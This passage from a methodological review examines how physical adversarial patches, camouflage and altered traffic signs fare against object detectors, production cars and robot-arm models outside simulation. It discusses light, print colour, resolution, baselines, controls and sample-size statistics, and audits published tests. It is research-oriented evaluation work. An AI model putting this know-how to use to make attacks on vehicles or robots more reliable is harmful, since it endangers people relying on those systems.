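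The overall agreement of 99.30% hides this distant error because the differences between the rebuilt scene and the photographs range from −5.3 to +17.5 points and largely cancel. The mix of photographs also hides it, since many are close, steep views, where both rates are near zero, and few are distant. The success rate of 0.19% for the close, steep views requires more than 500 photographs, because one success among fewer would give a higher rate. These views therefore make up about a quarter of the set or more. Given the overall rates, the two distant rows can then contain at most about 13% of the photographs.

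If all eight rows counted equally, the rebuilt scene would average 43.2%, the pasted pattern 42.1% and the photographs 39.3%. The pasted pattern would then appear more accurate than the rebuilt scene, with 97.2% agreement with the photographs against 96.1%, even though it is wrong by 60 points in one row. Averaging the absolute error in each row keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling, and gives 6.3 points for the rebuilt scene and 19.0 for the pasted pattern.

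Errors can also cancel within a row, because Yuan and Zhang compare success rates rather than individual pairs of images. If the attack succeeds in 60% of the photographs and 60% of the renders, the two could still disagree on up to 80% of the poses. The rows also seem to contain different mixtures of objects, because distance alone can hardly explain why the printed patch almost never worked in steep views from under a metre but worked in two thirds of steep views from 1 to 3 metres. Comparing columns within a row is safe because the poses match, but comparing rows may mix the effects of distance and object.

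### A screen in front of cardboard figures

Bagley and colleagues designed their laboratory protocol around the screen stage, which leaves out printing. They used life-size cardboard figures of six celebrities, so the pose and clothing stayed the same from one patch to the next. They varied the distance and the camera's angle, which changed by up to 45° to either side and up to 20° up or down. At each position they also showed a black screen and a patch of random noise. The black screen measures the effect of covering part of the figure, and the noise measures the effect of adding any busy pattern.

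For each patch, Bagley and colleagues took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores. The optimised patches generally had less effect as the camera moved away, but at some distances the scores jumped sharply. To explain the jumps, they suggest ambient light and losses in the imaging process. Light is an unlikely cause because they controlled it, and neither printing nor a change of pose can be responsible.

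The protocol also narrows down the cause of a second failure. In digital tests, patches made for the detector YOLOv2 worked well against some other detectors, lowering the average precision of the smallest YOLOv5 model from 100 to between 27 and 35. In physical tests, Bagley and colleagues found the transfer too weak to report, and they attribute this to degradation between the digital and physical domains. If those tests showed the patches on the screen, ink did not contribute to the degradation.

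A screen emits light, so it looks brighter than paper would in a dim room. Its colours may also shift when the camera views it from the side, so a viewing-angle test on a screen measures the effects of the screen as well as the pattern. The results don't show how much of the attack's digital effect remained in the physical test, because the digital test measured average precision on photographs of real people and the physical test measured detector confidence on cardboard.

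### Printed colour

Printers change colours substantially. Shrestha and colleagues measured a median error of 14.4 across their 216-colour chart, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Average colour strength fell by 46%.

The effect on the attack is much less clear. A comparison of patches designed with and without the printer's limits used three random starting points, all in simulation. Designing for the printer raised the success rate from 65.5% to 77.5% against one segmentation model, but lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4% against a model that finds objects from a written description. The comparison measures the effect of designing for a printer, but not what happens when somebody prints a pattern designed without those limits.

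A single measure of colour error may not predict the loss. Shrestha and colleagues optimised patches with three palettes that matched the printer's in number of colours, lightness and colour strength, but used different hues. The patches' success rates ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. Changing the number of colours or their strength made less difference, though they ran only one optimisation per palette.

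Other studies measured the change in colour without separating its effect on the attack. *DOEPatch* (2023) printed a patch on a cotton T-shirt, photographed it, and compared its hues and smoothness with those of the digital file. *TRAP* (2026) printed a colour board, photographed it in place, and trained a small network to predict how each digital colour would look. The network is a good way to correct colours during optimisation, but it cannot show whether the printer, the camera or the light caused the loss, because it learns their combined effect.

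So the evidence that colour errors weaken an attack comes from digital imitations such as the 20% colour changes above. Those changes were random, so they partly average out when the camera records several printed dots as one pixel, unlike a consistent error such as a printer making every red too dull.

### Light

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) ran the most systematic physical test of how light affects an attack in *Breaking the Illusion*. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket and a few other objects indoors, and placed among them a printed patch meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting anything. They changed one condition at a time, first in the room and then in software.

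The room's brightness was varied from 4 to 61 lux while the camera's exposure stayed fixed. The printed patch stopped working once parts of the image became so bright that the camera recorded them as pure white. Dimmer light only slightly reduced the patch's effect. Varying brightness over the same range in software made no difference to the effect. Only the light changed during the physical test, so overexposure is a measured cause of the loss, at least for this patch.

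A second type of patch, which must overlap its target, gave conflicting results. As the light rose from 6 to 61 lux, YOLOv5's confidence in a picture of a person fell from 0.54 to 0.01, so brighter light helped the attack. But its confidence in the tennis racket rose from 0 to 0.71, so the attack on the racket got weaker. Schack and colleagues give clean scores only for normal light, so part of either change could come from the detector itself rather than the patch.

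Their most striking number is harder to interpret. They lit the scene with a coloured lamp, then trained a small neural network to imitate the lamp's effect by adjusting hue, brightness, contrast and saturation in software. With the patch present, YOLOv3 had a mean average precision of 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation. They call this a discrepancy of about 64% in patch performance, but it compares only the detector's scores with the patch present. The patch's effect is the amount it lowers the score, which also depends on the score without the patch. If the detector scored 0.80 without the patch in both cases, the patch's effect under the real lamp was 61% of its effect in the imitation. If it scored 0.50, the figure was 28%.

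The image differed between the tests, as well as the lamp. The digital tests used the original file, while the physical ones used a print with duller colours and softer edges. The network had also learned from only 23 images and did not reproduce the lamp's effect accurately. Using a photograph of the print, taken under neutral light, in the digital scene would have removed the difference between the file and the print.

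Outdoor tests suggest that ordinary changes in light matter less. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) list results for printed patches on parked cars filmed from about 40 metres up. They credit these results to earlier work, apparently *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). With a patch on the roof, one car kept 25.1% of its normal detection score in sun and 25.5% in shade, while another kept 28.5% in sun and 19.7% in shade. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues' decals succeeded in 17.4% of morning views, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening, a much smaller range than they found for altitude.

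### Resolution

In that simulation, the decal's success rate in views from nearly overhead fell from 69.1% below 30 metres to 3.6% above 50 metres. An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height. Altitude was the main change, and the score counts only vehicles that the victim model detected without a decal, so this is good evidence that the attack weakens when the decal covers fewer pixels. The only success among the photographs of printed decals also came from the closest camera position.

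Physical tests usually vary distance, which changes the number of pixels but also the sharpness, the background and the detector's own performance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a test of defences against 30 printed patches, average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. The attack weakened with distance, as in most studies.

*AdvSerial* (2026) found the opposite. In good light, clean detectors stayed reliable while a person walked from 5 to 30 metres away. When the person carried the attack, detection worsened steadily with distance. The study attributes this to a distant person covering fewer pixels, which gives the detector less evidence for the attack to overcome. The study did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible. Distance removes detail from both the pattern and the person, and the result may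 depend on whose detail the detector loses first.

Changing the amount of detail in the image without moving the camera would avoid this confusion. Schack and colleagues did this by blurring their images in software. Under heavy blur, the detector did equally badly with and without the patch. The patch made a difference only when enough detail remained. The physical equivalent is to photograph the print from one position with two lenses, or at two image resolutions.

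If a coarser pattern works better, that is weaker evidence that shrinking caused the loss. Bagley and colleagues built patches from larger areas of uniform colour, which should survive shrinking. On the screen, these patches beat an older one at most distances. But they had also beaten it in the digital test, lowering average precision to 16 and 22, compared with 25 for the older patch, so they may just be stronger overall.

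### Surface shape and viewing angle

Researchers have measured how viewing angle affects flat patches in simulation and in the real world, and the results broadly agree. Schack and colleagues tilted their first patch by up to 40° about two axes without much loss of effect in either setting. Turning it more than 20° about the third axis, presumably the camera's line of sight, removed its effect in both. The digital patch was stronger throughout but failed at similar angles.

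How far a patch can tilt and still hide an object depends on the object. Tilting the second patch by 30° in one direction raised YOLOv5's confidence in the tennis racket from 0.13 to 0.77, while the bottle stayed undetected.

A curved or flexible surface may weaken an attack. *VFACamou* (2026) argues that attacks designed for rigid objects work poorly on people because their appearance changes with pose, clothing and viewpoint, but it does not measure this cause. Bagley and colleagues had only partial success when real people held their patches, but pose, position and lighting varied along with the surface, so the result does not show how much the surface mattered. None of these studies put the same print on a flat board and then on a curved one in the same place. The test would need only a sheet of paper and a cylinder. Renders of both shapes would show how much of any loss the simulator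 already predicts.

### Background

The best physical evidence that background matters comes from Huang and colleagues. Their 3D-printed objects had twice the success rate against one classifier on one background as on another. They filmed by hand, so the views may have differed somewhat too, but the difference in success rate is very large.

Yuan and Zhang tested the effect of background only in rendered images. A patch made for a book in one scene had almost no effect on the attack's success rate for books in other scenes. However, both the book and the room changed between scenes, so either could explain the result. Inserting the same digital book into several rooms would separate the two.

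The patch's position relative to its target is easier to test. When Schack and colleagues moved their first patch around the picture in software, it stopped hiding the tennis racket once it was about 400 pixels away. Moving the printed patch in the room also changed which objects it hid.

Woo and Lee found that where an attack is placed can reverse its ranking between digital and physical tests. In their digital test, strips on the ground around a car lowered the detector's score by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. In the physical results they list, the roof patch was stronger. In sun, the detector's scores for the two cars were 25.1% and 28.5% of normal with the roof patch, but 42.9% and 74.8% with the strips. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* reports the same reversal.

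Woo and Lee attribute the difference to the roof patch being more consistently visible, but they did not test this. Resolution could also explain it. The printed strips were 20 cm wide, while the roof patch measured about 119 by 84 cm. If one pixel covers 5 cm of ground, a strip is four pixels wide and loses most of its pattern. Filming strips of two widths from the same height would show whether their width or position was responsible.

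## How to judge whether the physical half can be trusted

Looking for the cause of a loss is only worthwhile if the loss is real, and a physical score can be badly wrong even when every photograph is genuine. The checklist below runs from omissions that can make a result meaningless to those that only make it hard to check.

1. A clean baseline under the same conditions. Otherwise the victim model's ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attack.
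2. A control print of the same size and material, with a harmless or random pattern. Otherwise the optimised pattern gets the credit for what any unfamiliar print would do.
3. Enough independent runs. Otherwise luck can look like a reliable effect.
4. Several prints and several sites. Otherwise the result may hold only for one lucky print or one background.
5. A rule for choosing images, fixed before the test. Otherwise the tester can leave out awkward views after seeing the results.
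6. A report of the failed attempts. Otherwise a reader can't tell a pattern that usually works from the best of twenty.
7. Published photographs and code. Otherwise nobody else can recount the successes, change the confidence threshold or repeat the attack.

### What baselines and controls catch

A baseline matters most when detection is already difficult. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* includes a simulated test with 70% to 90% of the car hidden. The detector missed the camouflaged car in every image, but it also missed the clean car 82% to 89% of the time, depending on the distance. The camouflage therefore added only 11 to 18 percentage points to the miss rate, though the study presents the result as strong robustness to occlusion.

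The baseline also has to come from the same time of day. If a tester photographs the clean car at noon and the camouflaged one at four o'clock, the difference in results is partly due to the change in sunlight. Alternating clean and attacked runs avoids this, because a change in the light then affects both about equally.

The effect of a random pattern depends on the victim model, so a control result for one model doesn't apply to another. In the digital test by Bagley and colleagues, a random patch had 10% of the effect of one of the optimised patches against YOLOv2, but 44% against DETR. In the FPA study's CARLA test, random camouflage had 22% of the full effect against YOLOv5 and 50% against RT-DETR. The physical half of that study included no random pattern, so some of the effect on the model car may come from covering it in any busy print.

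Robot models show the same variation. Han and colleagues found that, on one group of simulated tasks, a harmless patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 11.6% to 38.0% but raised π0-FAST's only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

A useful control is the optimised pattern cut into small squares and shuffled. It has the same colours, ink and area, so any difference in effect must come from the arrangement. The control matters less when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, because a random pattern may well hide a car or confuse a robot but will rarely get a turtle classified as a rifle.

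### How many runs are enough

The universal patch of Lu and colleagues made a real robot arm fail in all nine runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 66% to 100%. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of nine failures is $p^9$. The lower limit of an exact two-sided 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 2.5%. Solving $p^9 = 0.025$ gives $p \approx 0.66$.

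For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the lower limit is the success rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. This interval is usually called "exact binomial" or "Clopper–Pearson" in statistics software.

| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 9 of 9 | 66% to 100% |
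| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% to 100% |

The more familiar margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, fails when every trial has the same outcome. It comes to zero, as if three successes in three trials had proved a rate of exactly 100%. Wang and colleagues drove production cars past printed signs three times per combination. They write that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results didn't vary. That is true of tests that divide by the standard deviation, but an exact interval doesn't need variation.

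The nine robot runs covered three tasks, with three runs each. If the runs within a task always turn out alike, the nine runs give only three independent results, and the lower limit drops from 66% to 29%.

### Photographs of the same object are not independent

Photographs from one place share the light, the background and often the angle. If the attack works in one of them, it will probably work in the next. The effective sample size is the number of independent photographs that would give the same precision:

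$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of images, $m$ is the number in each group, and $r$ is the correlation between results in the same group. If $r$ is 0, the images are independent. If $r$ is 1, every image in a group has the same result, and the effective sample size is the number of groups.

The FPA study took 100 photographs of each pattern, in three places and at three distances. That makes nine groups of about 11. The study doesn't give results for each group, but suppose $r$ is 0.5. Then

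$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1 + 10.1 \times 0.5} \approx 16.5$$

so the 100 photographs carry about as much information as 16 or 17 independent ones. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 24.

Taking more photographs in the same places barely raises the effective sample size, which is still only about 18 with 1,000 photographs in the same nine groups. Spreading the original 100 photographs over 18 groups raises it to about 30. A tester with limited time therefore gains more from photographing new places than from adding angles in the old ones.

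Testers can estimate $r$ from their own results. Let $p$ be the overall success rate and $v$ the variance of the groups' success rates. For groups of equal size,

$$r \approx \frac{m\,v / [p(1-p)] - 1}{m-1}$$

Suppose the nine groups have success rates of 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100%. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 37 points, which gives an $r$ of about 0.5. If the photographs were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 15 points. Nine groups give only a rough estimate of $r$, so it's worth repeating the calculation with a higher and a lower value.

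The same formula applies to repeated robot tasks. Lu and colleagues ran each set of simulated tests as ten tasks with ten trials each. If $r$ were also 0.5 there, the 100 trials would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones. For video, the natural group is one complete pass, however many frames it contains.

The formula can't correct for a factor that never varied. If every photograph shows the same print, the interval applies only to that print, and the data can't be used to estimate how another copy would perform.

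### An interval for the difference between the halves

Checking whether the two halves' confidence intervals overlap can miss real differences between them. Suppose an attack succeeds in 65 of 100 independent simulated images and 50 of 100 independent photographs. The intervals, roughly 56–74% and 40–60%, overlap, but the difference is 15 points with a margin of error of 13.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

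When images come in groups, the simplest way to get an interval for the difference between the physical and simulated attack effects is to resample whole groups. Suppose the test has nine groups, each with clean and attacked photographs and the matching renders. The computer draws nine groups at random, allowing repeats, so one group may appear twice and another not at all. It calculates the attack effect in each half from the drawn groups and subtracts one from the other. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

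For example, suppose the nine groups are the same size and the simulated attack effect exceeds the physical one by 5, 40, 12, 30, −4, 22, 35, 8 and 32 points. The average difference is 20 points, and resampling gives an interval from about 10 to 29. Resampled intervals tend to be too narrow with so few groups, so it is safer to report a $t$ interval calculated from the same nine differences, which runs from 8 to 32 points.

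Photographs from the same place resemble each other, and drawing whole groups preserves that resemblance. Drawing single photographs would treat them as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. If the simulated images don't match the photographs, the computer should draw groups from each half separately.

Resampling also works for average precision, which has no simple formula for its margin of error. The software recalculates the whole precision–recall curve for each draw. Resampling works for the retained share too, unless the simulated effect is close to zero in some draws. In that case, the difference in points is better to report.

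### Prints, cameras and selected results

Printing one pattern twice shows how much the printer varies, but measuring how much the attack method varies requires patterns from separate runs of the optimiser. Han and colleagues measured the variation between runs in simulation, using three random starting points. When the patch covered 2% to 3% of the image, its success rate depended heavily on the starting point. At larger sizes, all three patches worked almost every time. A single pattern is therefore least representative when the attack is only just strong enough, which is also when a small loss of effectiveness in the physical test matters most.

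The camera should be treated the same way as the site. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection* argues that attacks are unstable and hard to reproduce because their designers have neglected the camera. The FPA study used one phone for all its photographs. Repeating a few of the positions with a second phone would take very little extra work.

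Choosing which images to count after taking them can change a result more than any of this. In the example with nine groups, the overall success rate is 50%, but a tester who drops the three worst groups because they judged the light unsuitable would report 70%. A rule fixed beforehand prevents this, for example one photograph every 15 degrees at each of three marked distances, with no exclusions unless the file is corrupt. In their simulated tests, Lu and colleagues similarly fixed the patch's position in advance for each set of tasks so that it wouldn't cover the objects.

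Unreported failures cause a related error. If a detector misses the clean object in 10% of runs and a tester tries 20 useless patterns once each, the chance that at least one appears to work is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If the paper describes only that pattern, readers can't tell that it was one of 20. Testers can avoid this error by testing the chosen pattern again on new photographs and reporting how many others they tried.

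Researchers sometimes disclose failures. Bagley and colleagues mention that their physical transfer tests went badly, though the numbers would have been more useful. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a researcher at Two Six Technologies analyses why two ideas left out of a forthcoming paper failed. One was to hide a person from a detector with small squares of coloured duct tape.

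### An audit of the physical halves

The table checks the earlier studies against the first four items. The other three are hard to check from a published paper, because discarded photographs and abandoned patterns usually go unreported. The last column lists the largest separate units behind each result, since these limit the effective sample size.

| Physical test | Clean baseline | Harmless control | Images or runs | Separate units |
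|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAUCA*, 1:12 car | yes | no | 552 per pattern | 3 places |
| *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, 1:24 car | yes | no | 100 per pattern | 3 places, 3 distances |
| *R-PGA*, 1:24 car | yes | no | about 1,200 per pattern | 3 light levels |
| Di and colleagues, Peugeot | daytime only | no | 394 by day, clean and camouflaged together | 1 car |
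| Zhu and colleagues, infrared stickers | yes | yes | 3,688 in total | 2 cars, 30 videos |
| Kong and colleagues, billboards | yes | yes, an ordinary advertisement | 20 frames per advertisement | apparently 1 pass each |
| Athalye and colleagues, turtle and baseball | yes | no | 100 per object | 1 print each |
| Cao and colleagues, small cone | yes | no | 20 positions | 1 print |
| Goel and colleagues, USB plugs | yes | no | 40 per plug | 2 altered shapes |
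| Yang and colleagues, sphere | yes | no | not stated | 5 tasks |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, robot arm | yes | no | 50 per task | 2 tasks |
| Lu and colleagues, robot arm | number of runs not stated | not stated | 9 | 3 tasks |
| Bagley and colleagues, cardboard figures | yes | yes | not stated | 6 figures |
| Yuan and Zhang, rebuilt scenes | success rate not stated | no | about 305 per scene | 7 scenes, 1 patch each |

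Most of these tests have a clean baseline, but most lack a harmless control. The missing control weakens the camouflage and robot results more than the turtle and baseball results, where the attacker needed a particular label. It also matters less for the USB plugs, where retraining the network served as a different kind of control.

The number of images is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. *R-PGA* has 12 times as many photographs per pattern as the FPA study, but if most of the variation comes from location and lighting, its results may be no more precise. Yuan and Zhang's seven scenes are more varied than those in either study, but each scene has its own patch, so the test can't show whether a poor result comes from a difficult scene or a weak patch.

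Researchers publish code more often than photographs. Lu and colleagues released the code for their attack, which others can use to make new patches but not to recount the original robot runs. For a detector test, the photographs are often more valuable than the code, because anyone can run a different model on them or change the confidence threshold.

### Surveys and retests

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) finds that researchers have no common framework for evaluating attacks. Even when two studies use the same measure, differences in light, distance, angle and background prevent a fair comparison. The survey recommends a standard set of test environments that covers both laboratory and everyday conditions.

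*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) recommends that papers go beyond single images and report whether an attack persists over time, whether it works on both visible-light and infrared cameras, and how realistic the object carrying the pattern is. The evidence a paper needs depends on its claim. Claiming that a jacket defeats a surveillance system requires showing that it keeps working as the wearer walks past, but a claim about how a detector responds to photographs doesn't require that test.

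Retesting many attacks under identical conditions would make their results comparable. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this for 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors in more than 8,000 tests, all in simulation. The tests can show which attacks are stronger in the same simulated scene, but not which ones still work when printed.

Wang and colleagues ran the most informative physical retest. They chose three published attacks that hide traffic signs (RP2, SIB and FTE). None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted all three teams. They then checked the rebuilt versions using the original models and distances.

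| Attack | Original model, published | Original model, rebuilt | Other models, published | Other models, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

The rebuilt attacks were about as strong as the originals, or stronger, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the low success rate on production cars. The last two columns show that comparing figures from separate papers can be misleading. FTE had by far the highest published success rate on models other than the one it was made for, but the lowest when Wang and colleagues tested all three attacks on the same six models. The original teams had used different models and test conditions, so FTE's published lead was not necessarily an error.

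The production-car tests had a good clean baseline, since every car displayed the unaltered signs in all three runs for each type of sign it could recognise. Wang and colleagues tested only on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep the brightness between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. This makes the runs comparable, but the results cover only one kind of weather at one site.

Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack succeeded. Three failures are weak evidence about a single combination, since its true success rate could still be as high as 71%. The 28 failing combinations together are much stronger evidence that success rates were low. If each had a 10% success rate, the chance of 84 failures in 84 independent runs would be about 1 in 7,000.

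The tests are much weaker evidence about cars in general. Both successes were on the same car model, and with one vulnerable model out of four, the interval for the share of vulnerable models runs from about 1% to 81%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure counts all the vehicles sold by five brands, and they tested one recent model from each of four, so it reflects the brands' sales without showing how similar their cars are.

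Three runs per sign took more than two hours for each car. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Alternating clean and attacked runs over several days would make that change useful, because the test would cover several kinds of light.

### What a single success proves

For some claims, one real success is enough, because it proves that an attack is possible. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) investigated whether commercial sign-recognition systems could be vulnerable. It reports signs that consistently fooled a production car in real driving, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Such a result refutes any claim that these systems are immune, and a manufacturer has good reason to investigate it without waiting for 30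 more drives.

Even a paper that claims only that an attack is possible needs the first two items on the checklist. If the car sometimes misses an unaltered sign, one missed sign doesn't show that the pattern on it caused the miss. Repeatedly adding and removing the pattern, as Han and colleagues did with their robot arm, makes a coincidence unlikely after very few trials.

A single success can't show how often the attack works, how much of the simulated effect survived, whether one pattern is better than another, or whether the attack works on other cars. One success in one trial is consistent with any success rate above 2.5%. According to Wang and colleagues, the two earlier studies that tried attacks on production cars made only one attempt per attack. One of these, the FTE study, reported success against a car it didn't identify, but the rebuilt FTE attack failed on all four car models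 in the retest.

Those two results are compatible. The attack fooled one car in the original test, but the retest shows that it doesn't fool production cars in general. Each combination in the retest had only three runs, all in bright afternoon sun, so the retest can't show that the four cars are immune to FTE.
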